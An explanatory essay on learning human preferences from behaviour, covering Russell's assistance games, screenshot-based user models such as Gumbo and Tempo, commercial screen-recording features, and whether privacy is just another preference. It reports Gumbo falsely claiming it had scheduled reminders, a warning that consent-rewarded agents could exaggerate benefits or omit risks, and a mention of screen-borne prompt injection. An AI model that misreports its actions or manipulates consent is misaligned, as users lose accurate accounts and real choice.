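# Learning human preferences from behavior, and the surveillance it may require

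## How a machine learns what people want by watching them

Preference learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research, aims to build machines that use evidence to estimate what a person wants, then act on the estimate. The evidence can be an answer to a question, a purchase, a route across a city or a film that someone switches off halfway through. Economists and product designers have long done a simpler version. They ask people to choose between cars with different paint colors and seating, and work out how much people care about each feature. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wants to make preference learning central to AI. He proposes that machines should serve human preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn them chiefly from what people do. If engineers took the proposal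 literally, a helpful machine would have a reason to watch as much of a person's life as it could.

### Three principles, and what counts as behavior

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) put the proposal into three principles, meant as guidance for developers, not as laws for machines to obey. The first is that the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as far as possible. The second is that the machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are. The third is that the "ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior."

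Preferences in this sense include much more than tastes in food. Russell asks the reader to imagine two films, each showing in full detail a life she might lead. Her preferences include anything that would make her choose one life over the other, even if it lies far in the future. Almost everything a person does is relevant to preferences this broad.

The third principle gives the word "preference" a definite meaning, which is needed because no machine can inspect a preference directly. Russell ties preferences to choices, and thinks it is probably meaningless to speak of a preference that could never affect any choice, actual or hypothetical. A person can still have a preference that no one has ever seen her act on. The principle also explains how a machine becomes more useful over time, since each choice carries some information about the preferences behind it. It identifies human behavior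 as the source of evidence but doesn't specify how much of it a machine should observe.

Russell (2022) defines behavior broadly in *If We Succeed*, counting choices, inaction, commands, requests and permissions, as well as the objects people make and the social structures they live in. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he said that asking for a cup of coffee is fairly clear evidence of what someone wants. Leaving a question unanswered is evidence too, perhaps that the person dislikes the line of questioning. In *Human Compatible*, his examples include Sumerian records of copper traded for barley and the contents of people's homes. An alien who looked through the windows while everyone was on holiday could infer from the carpets that humans like soft floors, and from the vases in the middle of tables that they do not want the vases to break.

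Since speech counts as behavior, a machine that only asks questions and listens to the answers satisfies the third principle as well as one with a camera. But Russell's first reason for optimism is that raw data are abundant, because billions of machines collect them by camera, keyboard and touch screen and share them with one another. He notes in parentheses that privacy constraints apply. He also thinks it is reasonable to expect future systems to keep a separate preference model for every person on Earth, given that Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles.

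The alternative is to write the goals down. Russell calls this the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimizes it. He objects that nobody can specify one completely. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that people asked what they want from a self-driving car answer "collision avoidance," but that a car pursuing only that goal drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. She has often sat behind one that had stalled in a San Francisco street for something like a plastic bag in the wind. Engineers can add a goal after each such failure, but the list will still be incomplete.

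Some preferences would be missing from any written list because nobody would think to add them. In Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a podcast interview, Russell observed that no book on human needs mentions what color people want the sky to be, because until now no one has been in a position to change it. Other preferences are unknown even to the person who has them. Russell has never tasted durian, a fruit that people tend to love or detest, so he cannot say whether he would like it. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* concludes that technology must respond to values that people "cannot necessarily articulate."

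### Working backwards from actions to goals

The technique behind the third principle is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, and the system finds the behavior that earns the highest score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behavior and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Russell arrived at the idea in the late 1990s, when he and two colleagues hoped to train a simulated insect to move like a real one. They had plenty of recorded movement but no idea what reward to use, so he set out to infer the reward from the movement.

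Russell gives the example of model helicopters, which expert pilots can put through loops and spirals. Copying the pilot's control movements works badly because conditions are never quite the same from one flight to the next. Pieter Abbeel's program instead inferred the path the pilot was trying to fly, and then flew it better than the pilot, whose reactions were slower.

Inverse reinforcement learning treats the person being observed as if she were alone. That assumption fails once she knows that a machine is learning from her. A surgeon with a student beside her explains her steps and points out mistakes to avoid, which she would have no reason to do if she were alone. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, models this situation as what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in a shared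 world and receive exactly the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, usually written θ (theta), which represents what the human wants and which only the human observes. Both players know the prior, which is the probability of each possible θ at the start. Because they share one reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although nobody programmed either aim.

Russell's paperclip game gives a numerical example of this. Harriet's values for a paperclip and a staple add up to a dollar, say 45 cents and 55 cents. The robot initially considers every split equally likely. Harriet moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each; the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Without the robot, Harriet would make two staples, worth $1.10 to her. With the robot watching, she makes one of each, worth $1.00, because the robot will respond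 with 50 of each, worth $50. If she made two staples, the robot would make 90 staples, worth $49.50, so making one of each loses her ten cents on her own work but gains her fifty cents on the robot's.

In the solution of the game, she makes one of each whenever she values a paperclip at between 44.6 and 55.4 cents. A program that assumed she was working alone would wrongly conclude that she values the two items exactly equally. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a study of assistance games, makes the general point that how much an action reveals depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else. Since she can compute the robot's belief as well as the robot can, she has reason to choose her actions partly for their effect on that belief.

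### From a choice to a belief

People also make mistakes. Someone who loses at chess has played at least one bad move, and a machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that she wanted to lose. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that people pick better options more often than worse ones, though not every time. The standard formula makes the probability of an action rise exponentially with its value to the person:

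P(a | θ) = exp(β · Q(a, θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′, θ))

Here Q(a, θ) is the value of action a to someone whose preferences are θ. The denominator sums over all the actions a′ open to her, so the probabilities add up to one. The number β measures how reliably she chooses well. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the best option.

Suppose an assistant that books flights for Harriet is programmed with two hypotheses. The first is that she prefers aisle seats to window seats by 1.1 units of value, and the second is that she prefers window seats by the same amount. According to the formula with β set to 1, she will choose the aisle about three times in four if the first hypothesis is true and about one time in four if the second is. Each aisle seat she chooses is therefore three times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second.

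The program uses Bayes' rule to update its belief. It multiplies the old odds between two hypotheses by the probability of the new evidence under the first, divided by its probability under the second. If the program starts at even odds and Harriet keeps choosing the aisle, its belief changes as follows.

| Aisle seats chosen | Odds that she prefers the aisle | Belief | Gain in percentage points |
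|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 2.4 |

Each aisle seat multiplies the odds by the same factor but raises the program's confidence by less than the one before. A window seat would cancel one aisle seat, lowering that confidence from 90 percent back to 75. The confidence can get close to 100 percent but never reach it, and the program's belief will approach the truth only if the truth was among the hypotheses it started with.

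A program can learn about Harriet's preferences even when she does nothing. In Russell's version of the example, she accepts the window seat the airline gave her and never opens the seat map. This is evidence against a strong preference for the aisle, provided that she noticed which seat she had and was not in a hurry. A program could check both assumptions if it had her calendar and a record of what she looked at on the screen, so observing more of her behavior would help it interpret this one choice.

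### Observing, inferring, storing and acting

Engineers can separate "watching" into four operations. An assistant observes Harriet when it logs that she chose an aisle seat. It infers when it raises its estimate of the probability that she prefers aisle seats from 50 to 75 percent. It stores when it keeps the log, the estimate or both, and it acts when it books her an aisle seat.

A machine can do some of these things without the others. After three bookings, the single figure "27 to 1" summarizes all the evidence those bookings provide about the program's two hypotheses, so it could delete the log and book equally well. The log would become useful again if someone later thought of a third hypothesis, such as that Harriet wants the aisle only on long flights. The program can also keep making inferences after it stops observing. It could use the same three bookings to guess that Harriet has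 a bad back or a bladder complaint. Its actions can also reveal an inference to others, because colleagues who travel with Harriet will see where it has seated her.

Whether any of this harms her privacy depends on what privacy is, and there are three common accounts. On the first, a person has privacy to the extent that others lack access to her. The legal scholar Ruth Gavison gave a well-known version in 1980, in which privacy shrinks as others learn more about someone, pay her more attention or come physically closer. On this account, Harriet loses privacy even when she consents, though her consent makes the loss permissible. Awkwardly, the account implies that a castaway whom no one can find has perfect privacy. It also leaves open whether a program whose records no human reads counts as one of the "others."

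The second account defines privacy as control. Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) described it as people's claim to decide when, how and to what extent others receive information about them. Under this definition, an assistant that Harriet switched on, and can switch off, would leave her privacy intact no matter how much it recorded. Critics reply that someone who freely publishes every detail of her life has used her control and has no privacy left. Control is also harder to exercise over inferences than over records, because Harriet cannot decide whether to disclose a conclusion she does not know anyone could draw.

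Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, developed the third account, contextual integrity, in the 2000s. On her view, privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of its setting. Whether a flow fits those norms depends on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes. A patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor loses no privacy, but the doctor breaks the norms of medicine if he repeats them to her employer. Harriet's taste in seats may properly pass from her to whoever books her flights, but a guess about her bladder that passes to an insurer is a different flow, even though it comes from the same three bookings. The account's weak point is that it relies on settled norms, and a machine that observes someone's work, family life and medical appointments belongs to no single setting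 with such norms.

### The reason to collect more

Russell's machine has a measurable reason to keep gathering evidence about what people want. In an example from Russell's book, a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Harriet. As far as it can tell, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10. If the robot books without asking, the expected value is 10. If it asks, there is a 40 percent chance that she refuses, for a value of 0, and a 60 percent chance that she agrees, for an average value of 30. The expected value of asking is therefore 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking.

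For a machine that reasons in this way, free information never makes a decision worse on average, and it helps only if some possible finding would change the decision. Russell then refines the model by adding a penalty for taking up Harriet's time, so the robot asks less often when it is nearly sure of the answer. The penalty applies to questions but not to quiet observation, which does not interrupt her. Unless the designers add a separate penalty for observation, the refinement makes watching more attractive than asking.

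Designers cannot simply cut off the evidence either. As Russell points out, uncertainty about the objective makes a difference only if the machine can learn more. A robot that could neither ask Harriet nor observe her would treat the hotel as worth its average of +10 and book it, just like the fixed-objective machines he wants to replace. His proposal therefore requires some information to flow from person to machine, but leaves open how much, and how the machine should treat the people it learns from. A machine that earns its reward by knowing preferences has an incentive to collect more evidence about them, and some people do not want to provide it.

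## The case for an assistant that sees as much as possible

Some researchers and companies want an assistant to collect as much information as people will let it. They argue that any request leaves out most of the circumstances an assistant needs to answer well, so the person has to explain them. People explain them badly, get tired of doing so, and never turn many of their needs into requests at all. An assistant that had already seen the circumstances would spare them the work.

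### What people leave unsaid

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest version of this argument. It describes a system that learns about people from their screens. In one example, someone working on the paper itself typed "help me with this section." With only that request, a language model would have to ask which section. The system had been taking screenshots, so it could give the model these details: the writer was working on the applications section, had just read an essay on unobtrusive computing, and had an advisor who wanted more on software agents. The model then drafted a paragraph that used all of this.

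Without such a record, the user has to rebuild the context turn by turn and correct each wrong assumption, which many people find tiresome. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, quotes a newsletter that addresses midlife women "tired of re-explaining your life to ChatGPT" and recommends telling the program once, for instance, that the user is a working mother with two children and a business. Gaertner distrusts how companies sell this kind of memory, but he grants that it brings such a woman real relief.

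People also cannot explain needs they have not noticed. When a friend's wedding invitation appeared on the lead author's screen, the system guessed that the author would need a suit and, without being asked, found a place to rent one within a student's budget. This is a small example of Russell's point that no written list would mention the color of the sky, because people leave out whatever has not yet come up.

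An assistant that sees only one application may not be able to tell what matters even there. Shaikh and colleagues complain that today's software has "pinhole views of users." Shaikh, the lead author, once overlooked a conference's early registration deadline because the notice arrived among messages about ice cream recipes, billing and a job opening. When the researchers asked a language model to pick out the important notifications, it let all of them through. They then told it what their system had learned, which was that Shaikh was happy as a doctoral student, had a deadline coming, usually ignored billing notices and made ice cream on weekends. With that context, the model passed on only the registration notice.

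The authors chose these examples, which all come from the lead author's own computer. They show what the system can do when it works well, but the tests with other people are better evidence.

### A model built from screenshots

The system, called a general user model, keeps a running set of ordinary-language statements about a person, each with a confidence score. It builds this set in four steps.

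Whenever the user types or clicks, the program takes a screenshot, and a model that can read images transcribes the screen and describes what the user did. The program accepts any input a large model can read. When the lead author gave it exercise logs and step counts as plain text, it concluded, with a confidence of 0.6, that the author was putting a paper deadline ahead of exercise. A filter tries to discard whatever the user would not want recorded.

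Next, a language model proposes statements about the user. It must write out its reasoning before reaching a conclusion. From screenshots of someone switching between a writing program and a recipe video, it reasoned that the user seemed distracted and then proposed that the user "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing." It also rates its confidence in each statement from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to 0 to 1. The statement that a friend has invited the user to a wedding gets 1.0 because the invitation is on the screen, while the statement that the user needs a suit gets 0.4.

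Each statement also receives a decay score, which determines how fast it loses weight in later searches:

weight = relevance × exp(−2 × decay × age in days)

A statement with a decay score of 0.1 keeps about 82 percent of its weight after a day and 25 percent after a week. With a score of 0.4, it keeps 45 percent after a day and almost nothing after a week. Even a lasting fact fades unless new evidence leads the program to write it again. However, an application can turn off the decay when it searches.

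In the third step, the program retrieves older statements related to the new one. It searches by keyword, applies the decay, and ranks results lower if they repeat each other. A language model then sorts the remaining results into identical, similar and unrelated statements.

Finally, the program revises its statements as new evidence arrives. After the same user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, it merged the old statement with the new one, wrote that the user is "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes," and raised its confidence from 6 to 10. Contrary evidence lowers the score. A statement that falls to zero stays in the record, but searches skip it by default.

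The program that booked Harriet's flights weighed two hypotheses that a programmer had given it. The general user model writes its own hypotheses as it goes, so it can arrive at one that no programmer foresaw. But its confidence scores come from asking a language model for a number, not from a fixed rule like Bayes', and only a test can show whether they are accurate.

To put the model to use, Shaikh and colleagues built an assistant named Gumbo. Each new statement prompts it to think of five suggestions, and it then decides whether any is worth an interruption. It estimates the probability p that the user would value the suggestion, the benefit B if so, the cost W of a useless interruption and the cost M of a missed opportunity. It speaks up when

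p × B − (1 − p) × W > −p × M

Suppose B is 6, W is 3 and M is 2. At p = 0.4, speaking is worth 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6 and silence is worth −0.8, so Gumbo makes the suggestion. At p = 0.2, speaking is worth −1.2 and silence −0.4, so it stays silent. This formula still let too many suggestions through because it evaluates each one separately, so Gumbo also makes at most one suggestion a minute. If Gumbo can do the task itself without irreversible effects, it does so and shows the result. For example, it will look for suit rentals but will not order a suit.

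Like the penalty that Russell gave his hotel robot, the formula has a cost for bothering the user and none for taking a screenshot.

### Testing the model on other people

Shaikh and colleagues first tested the model on email. Eighteen people, most of them recruited at an academic institution, exported the last 200 messages from their main Gmail inbox, and the program read them in order. Each person then judged whether 30 statements were accurate. Ten came from the full system, ten from a version without the search step, and ten from a version without search or revision.

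Participants judged 76 percent of the full system's statements accurate. The cut-down versions scored 73 and 74 percent, so searching and revising made no measurable difference to accuracy. A program can be accurate by stating the obvious, such as that the user is using a computer. But the extra steps did affect which statements people preferred. When participants compared sets of statements in pairs, the full system won 62 percent of its comparisons, and the other two versions won 46 and 42 percent.

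The steps also improved the confidence scores, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the program's confidence in each statement and the truth, counted as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false, so lower is better. A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. The full system scored 0.17, and the version that revised without searching scored 0.36.

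A program that answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25. One that knew 76 percent of its statements were true, and gave every statement 0.76, would score 0.18. The full system was therefore only slightly better than a program with no idea which of its statements were true. Its highest confidence ratings were reliable, since participants accepted every statement rated 10. Most of the error came from giving true statements too little confidence. The paper considers that kind of error preferable, because an assistant that is wrongly sure of someone's preferences will act on that mistake.

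Several participants thought the program had seen too little. "The emails I get on this account are not representative of my life," one wrote. Another found that the program had mistaken a phishing message for evidence of their interests.

In the second test, five people ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days, and it could see the whole screen. It only watched on the first day, then made suggestions for the next four. Participants judged 79 percent of the sampled statements accurate, which is within the margin of error of the email result. The Brier score was 0.28, worse than in the email test and worse than a program would get by answering 0.5 every time. The paper again attributes the error to underconfidence. On this evidence, seeing more of a person's life didn't make the statements more accurate or the confidence scores more informative, though the two tests used different people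 and neither compared a narrow view with a broad one for the same person.

Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions strong or excellent (6 or 7 on a seven-point scale), and all five came to their interviews excited about at least one. One participant was about to move across the country. Gumbo had inferred who the roommate was, what the two could afford and that the participant was worried. It worked backwards from the move-in date to a schedule and found moving companies, although half of the conversation with the roommate was not in English. Another participant habitually starts a bare outline for each new idea. Gumbo detected this habit and wrote such an outline for a theory the participant had been reading about. A third was planning a honeymoon and enjoys planning trips, so Gumbo offered a few ideas but did not plan the itinerary.

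About a fifth of the suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders, which it could not do. It connected a podcast to another participant's research without having listened to it. The connections were worthless, but the suggestion finally got the participant to listen. Other suggestions were for things people had already done. Participants were also split over statements about their feelings and abilities. One felt validated when the program mentioned the stress of unread email, while another found such statements judgmental.

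The most telling result for the argument about observation is that two of the five participants wanted to keep the program running afterwards and thought up ways to give it more data, despite having worried about privacy at the start. One wished it could have seen their phone as well, and another would have added more personal work. Shaikh and colleagues expect a feedback loop in which people share something, see the assistant improve, and share more. They also warn that this loop could backfire if the records leaked.

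A sample of five is too small to show how common this reaction is. The university's ethics board had capped the number at five, and all of them were acquaintances of the researchers or of those acquaintances. One said that without the trust that came with this connection, "I would never install this thing." The sample did not include people who would have refused. The researchers expect their results to hold mainly for technical users who already know AI.

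### From describing people to predicting them

Two studies from 2026, both involving members of the same group, extend the idea. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a person will do next. They used an archive of screenshots taken on 20 people's phones over four weeks in 2021, covering about 1,800 hours of screen time. A model turned the 1.9 million images into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, one for every 15 seconds or so. The researchers then trained a separate predictor for each person on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth.

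The predictor reads the person's last 16 actions, reasons about what is going on, and uses that reasoning to search its notes on the person's past. It then predicts the next eight actions. Training needs no effort from anyone, because the program can compare its predictions with what the person does next. Another language model scores how well they match from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 means the prediction had roughly the right activity but some details wrong.

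The predictors scored 0.38 on average, against 0.27 for the best general-purpose model given the same history. About 17 percent of their predictions scored at least 0.5, rising to 26 percent among the 10 percent made with the most confidence. High scores are hard to reach because a person with a phone can do thousands of different things next. Some people were easier to predict than others, and someone who used a phone almost entirely for online surveys was much easier than most.

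One of the study's experiments bears on how much an assistant gains from a long record. For five of the people, the researchers removed the predictor's ability to search its notes, and its average score fell from 0.38 to 0.32. The score dropped for three of them and barely changed for the other two, so a long record improved predictions considerably for some people and very little for others.

Predicting what someone will do is also different from knowing what she wants. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of a habitual procrastinator: an assistant that acted on accurate predictions of her behavior would help her procrastinate. Such an assistant also needs evidence about which habits a person wants to break.

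*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) presents Tempo, a program that groups screenshots into actions, actions into recurring activities, and activities into long-term goals. From one author's music videos, food orders, family messages and searches for health-monitoring services, Tempo inferred a wish to stay close to family and culture while living abroad. Fourteen people ran it for a week and rated 80 percent of the goals it produced as accurate. One said the goals were "so much in the background" that they went unspoken, which is what advocates of observation would predict.

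Tempo also showed that behavior alone can leave a person's priorities unclear. Before the week began, each participant answered twelve questions about roles, routines, sources of stress and priorities. A second version of the program, run without the answers, was just as accurate, at 79 percent, but participants rated only 73 percent of its goals as reflecting their priorities, compared with 87 percent for the version that had the answers. Sapkota and colleagues explain that the same behavior can serve different goals. A person who looks up schools in another city may be building a stable home or leaving a place where she no longer belongs, and they write that more data or better models "cannot always resolve this ambiguity." Their remedy is to let people edit what the program concludes. The answers could also mislead the program, and one participant had to point out that he or she was not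 becoming a software engineer.

### A whole life in context

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has proposed an extreme version of such an assistant. In *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, Sequoia Capital's transcript of a 2025 event for startup founders, he says the ideal way to customize a model is to give a very small reasoning model "a trillion tokens of context" to hold a person's whole life. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read, and the context is everything a model has in view when it answers. OpenAI would never retrain the model for an individual user. The context would contain every conversation, book and email, and everything else the person had ever looked at, and "your life just keeps appending to the context." Altman said that this was not yet possible and called every other approach a compromise.

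A trillion tokens could hold every word a person reads and hears in a lifetime, with most of the space left for images and recordings. Someone who took in 100,000 words a day for 80 years would reach about three billion words, or roughly four billion tokens.

The general user model reduces its observations to statements, while Altman's ideal would keep everything. A full record, like the log of Harriet's flights, can be used to answer questions that nobody had in mind when the summary was written. But the paper on the next-action predictor cites evidence that filling a model's context indiscriminately adds noise and can make its answers worse, so the predictor searches its notes and reads only what it finds.

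Altman later told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Seven Big Thoughts on OpenAI's Strategy & Future*, that AI will remember every word a person has said and read every email, which even the best human assistant cannot do. He imagined a device that sits in on a meeting and whispers a question its owner is about to forget. Kantrowitz also saw a commercial motive, since people would find it hard to leave a chatbot that remembered that much. IANS's *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive assistance* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Altman was describing an assistant that "watches every meeting you're in, records every call," and said it might appear within six months. Users would choose which sources to connect, such as texts, email and documents, and the assistant would carry out tasks only with their permission. In Altman's example, it would improve a sales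 email as the user typed, drawing on past conversations with the customer.

### What companies already offer

Products have moved much of the way toward such an assistant. ChatGPT's first memory feature, in 2024, mostly saved what users told it to save. OpenAI has since added a process it calls dreaming, which reads past chats in the background and writes its own account of the user. In one example from *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a stronger version, a user asks what to buy for an underwater camera, and ChatGPT recommends parts that fit the equipment the user mentioned in earlier chats. The process also updates its account, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. Users can read a summary and correct it. Google lets people import their memories from a rival's assistant, and Microsoft's AI chief wrote that its Copilot remembers "not just what you said, but who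 you are," as Gaertner recounts.

Chat memory still depends on what people choose to type, but OpenAI has offered two features that record what they do on the computer. Like Shaikh and colleagues, OpenAI justifies one of these features, *Chronicle*, in its documentation by saying that users will have less context to restate. Chronicle takes pictures of a Mac's screen, sends selected ones to OpenAI's servers for processing, and saves the resulting notes on the user's computer. It deletes the pictures after six hours. OpenAI released it as an optional preview for Pro subscribers. Microsoft's Recall similarly saves snapshots of a Windows screen.

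Computer History, a ChatGPT feature from August 2026, logs clicks, keystrokes, shortcuts and switches between applications, but takes no pictures and records no sound. It keeps these events for up to 48 hours and turns them into written summaries. It is off by default. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* that the feature stores the summaries unencrypted and that OpenAI does not offer it in the European Economic Area or the United Kingdom.

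Even this thinner record can be useful. In 爱范儿's *ChatGPT 能监控电脑了，体验过后我决定让他多看两眼* (2026), a hands-on test from a Chinese technology site, the reviewer had closed a social media post about a shop and forgotten the shop's name. ChatGPT used the log to work out when the reviewer had been on the social media site, then looked up the page in the browser's history and read the name there. The reviewer also asked what they had been doing before lunch. The log showed no activity from about 12:01 until an edit at 12:48, so ChatGPT assumed this gap was the lunch break and described how far the article had got by then.

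OpenAI acknowledges some of the risks. It warns that other programs on the computer can read Chronicle's notes, and that a malicious web page could give the assistant instructions by displaying them on the screen. It tells users not to record meetings or messages with other people without those people's consent, and leaves users to pause the program when something they don't want it to remember appears on the screen.

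## The reply that a wish for privacy is one more preference to respect

A machine that followed Russell's three principles would have to work out for itself what its users would not want recorded, which is part of the work that OpenAI leaves to Chronicle's users. Russell's test for a preference, which compares films of two possible lives, also applies to privacy. Suppose that two films of Harriet's future differ only in that a program records her evenings at home in the first. If she would choose the second, she prefers privacy, and a machine that recorded her anyway would be failing at its own objective. Because the machine starts out uncertain whether she minds, it also has a reason to hold back, or to ask, before it begins recording. On this view, a wish for privacy is one more preference for the machine to learn about, like a taste for aisle seats.

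### From the principles to a machine that asks

This reply follows from Russell's principles, but he does not make it in *Human Compatible*. The book's index lists only two pages under "privacy," which come just after he describes assistants that would manage people's calendars, health and money. There he asks whether an assistant can be useful if it knows nothing about its user, and whether it can be useful without pooling information from many users. He answers "Probably not" to both questions. He says people need not give up their privacy, however, because learning algorithms can run on encrypted data. With secure multiparty computation, several parties can compute a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. Russell leaves open whether companies would adopt such methods without legal pressure. He expects people to trust an assistant only if its first duty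 is to them and not to the company that made it.

Encryption of this kind would protect Harriet from companies and other users. It would not limit what her own assistant knows about her, and in his first answer Russell assumes that the assistant knows a good deal. On the next page he describes a house with cameras and microphones whose software can work out whether the occupants are eating, asleep or lying helpless after a fall, without mentioning privacy. He later imagines a robot that learns Harriet's preferences "as unobtrusively as possible," a standard that a hidden camera could also meet.

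Two of his other claims are closer to the reply. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he reports that a robot unsure how people value some feature of the world will generally avoid changing it, which he calls "minimally invasive" behavior. That feature could be a vase, or the fact that nobody records what Harriet does in the evening. On Mindscape, he said that programmers need no special rules to make such a machine ask permission, because asking is rational while it is uncertain. His example was a machine that finds it could restore carbon dioxide levels by getting rid of all the people, and asks first because it does not know whether they want to live. A machine planning to record Harriet's evenings would have the same reason to ask.

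*Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats privacy as an assistance game in which the agent does not know how the user weighs the benefits of using her data against the risks. Each possible use of her data in each context has a score, which is positive if she thinks the benefit is worth the risk. The paper describes each context using the elements of contextual integrity.

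In the paper's example, a user wants a restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The agent could search her old conversations for places she has mentioned, so it explains this and asks if she is comfortable with it. She declines and asks for something popular. The agent then gives less weight to every hypothesis that she cares little about the privacy of those conversations. When she later wants a quick lunch, it neither searches them nor asks to. It would ask again only in a new kind of situation, or when the stakes were high and it was still unsure. This is a position paper that proposes a design and does not test it with users.

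### When asking is worth the trouble

Whether a machine would really ask depends on the numbers. The following example is an illustration, and its figures are invented. Suppose that letting an assistant watch is worth 4 to a user who does not mind and −6 to one who does, and that a question costs either of them 0.5 in time and annoyance. The assistant can watch without asking, ask and do as the user says, or abstain from watching. If p is the chance that the user minds, the expected values are:

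watch: 4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p

ask: 4(1 − p) − 0.5 = 3.5 − 4p

abstain: 0

| Chance that the user minds | Watch without asking | Ask first | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.80 | 3.42 | 0 | Watch |
| 8.3% | 3.17 | 3.17 | 0 | Watch or ask |
| 30% | 1.00 | 2.30 | 0 | Ask |
| 90% | −5.00 | −0.10 | 0 | Abstain |

At a 30 percent chance of objection the assistant asks, as the reply predicts. At 2 percent it watches without asking. If p is the chance of objection, asking beats watching only when 6p is greater than 0.5, or when p is above about 8.3 percent. Above 87.5 percent the assistant doesn't ask, because it is nearly sure of a refusal.

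The lower threshold is the penalty for asking a question divided by the harm of unwanted watching, so the benefit of 4 does not affect it. Unlike Russell's hotel robot, this assistant is penalized for unwanted watching, but it still watches when it estimates that objections are rare.

### The users the odds leave out

In the 2 percent case, 20 of every 1,000 users would refuse if asked. Asking everyone would cause 500 units of annoyance and spare those 20 a total of 120, so the assistant watches all 1,000 without asking. The 20 get no chance to refuse and may never learn that they were watched.

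A defender of the reply can point out that the assistant is supposed to estimate Harriet's preferences, not the average user's. Suppose she has taped over her laptop's camera, and people who mind being watched are five times as likely to do this as people who don't. By Bayes' rule, the 2 percent chance that she objects rises to 9.3 percent, so the assistant asks. The example also understates the case for asking, because a question takes a moment while watching continues. If the 4 and the −6 are daily values and one answer settles the matter for 100 days, asking is better than watching without asking whenever the chance that she objects exceeds 1 in 1,200.

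This is a good answer if one question is enough. It is weaker if Harriet is happy for the assistant to read her work email but not her messages to her sister, and has a third view about her bank statements. The assistant then has many questions to ask. Each would interrupt her and has only a small chance of preventing an offense, so the assistant will skip those whose expected benefit doesn't justify the interruption, and Harriet isn't guaranteed a say.

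### Watching in order to learn not to watch

The example also takes the chance that Harriet would object as given. In practice the machine would have to estimate it, and under the third principle it should do so from her behavior. But the behavior that would show how private she is, such as what she deletes and whom she confides in, is what a private person would least like a machine to see, so the machine might have to watch her for a month before learning that it should not have watched her at all.

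It could learn some of this in other ways, such as by asking her, since speech counts as behavior. It can also start from what people generally want. The alien who learned about carpets and vases by looking through the windows of empty houses would also have seen curtains, which suggest that people want privacy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent on a smartphone could begin with the permissions its owner has already given to other apps. If she has refused to share her location with nearly all of them, those refusals are useful evidence, and no one has to watch her do anything else to get it.

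Asking the user questions can also cause trouble. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends sharing activity data with a health application and explains that the user recently searched for diabetes products. The explanation reveals to her, and possibly to someone looking over her shoulder, that the agent has inferred an illness. They propose that agents give more general explanations, naming the kind of data they need rather than the particular searches. They also warn that an agent whose designers reward it for obtaining consent could learn to exaggerate the benefits or leave out the risks. An agent in a true assistance game would gain nothing by this, because its reward is the user's own, but designers can count consents much more easily than they can measure what a user wants.

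They also admit that a model of someone's privacy preferences is itself sensitive. A list of everything Harriet wants to hide would show a thief where to look. They propose keeping the model on her own device. To learn from many users at once, developers can have the devices send updates to a shared model instead of the data, with random noise added so that no one can infer an individual's data from the updates. This protects the list from outsiders, but the assistant still has to compile it.

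### What enough benefit can buy

Treating privacy as a preference also means that a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Suppose the −6 in the example combines the same benefit of 4 with a dislike of being watched worth −10. If a better assistant raised the benefit to 12, watching would be worth +2 even to a user who minds. The assistant would then watch everyone without asking, since no answer could change its decision, even though Harriet would dislike being watched as much as before.

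The natural defense is that the benefit of being watched counts only as much as Harriet values it. People do give up some privacy for a benefit, as when a patient agrees to a monitor by her hospital bed. If Harriet cares about having a choice, that is a preference too, and the machine should apply a heavy penalty to watching her without permission. But this protects her only as far as the machine correctly estimates how much she values each of these things, and people who regard privacy as a right deny that it should be weighed against other preferences at all.

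A machine may also weigh a person's wish for privacy against benefits to other people. Russell accepts that machines serving many people must make trade-offs among them, and Zhang and colleagues say that their formula could be extended to include public safety or benefits to the community. If a machine counted those things, the gain to Harriet's neighbors might outweigh her dislike of being watched.

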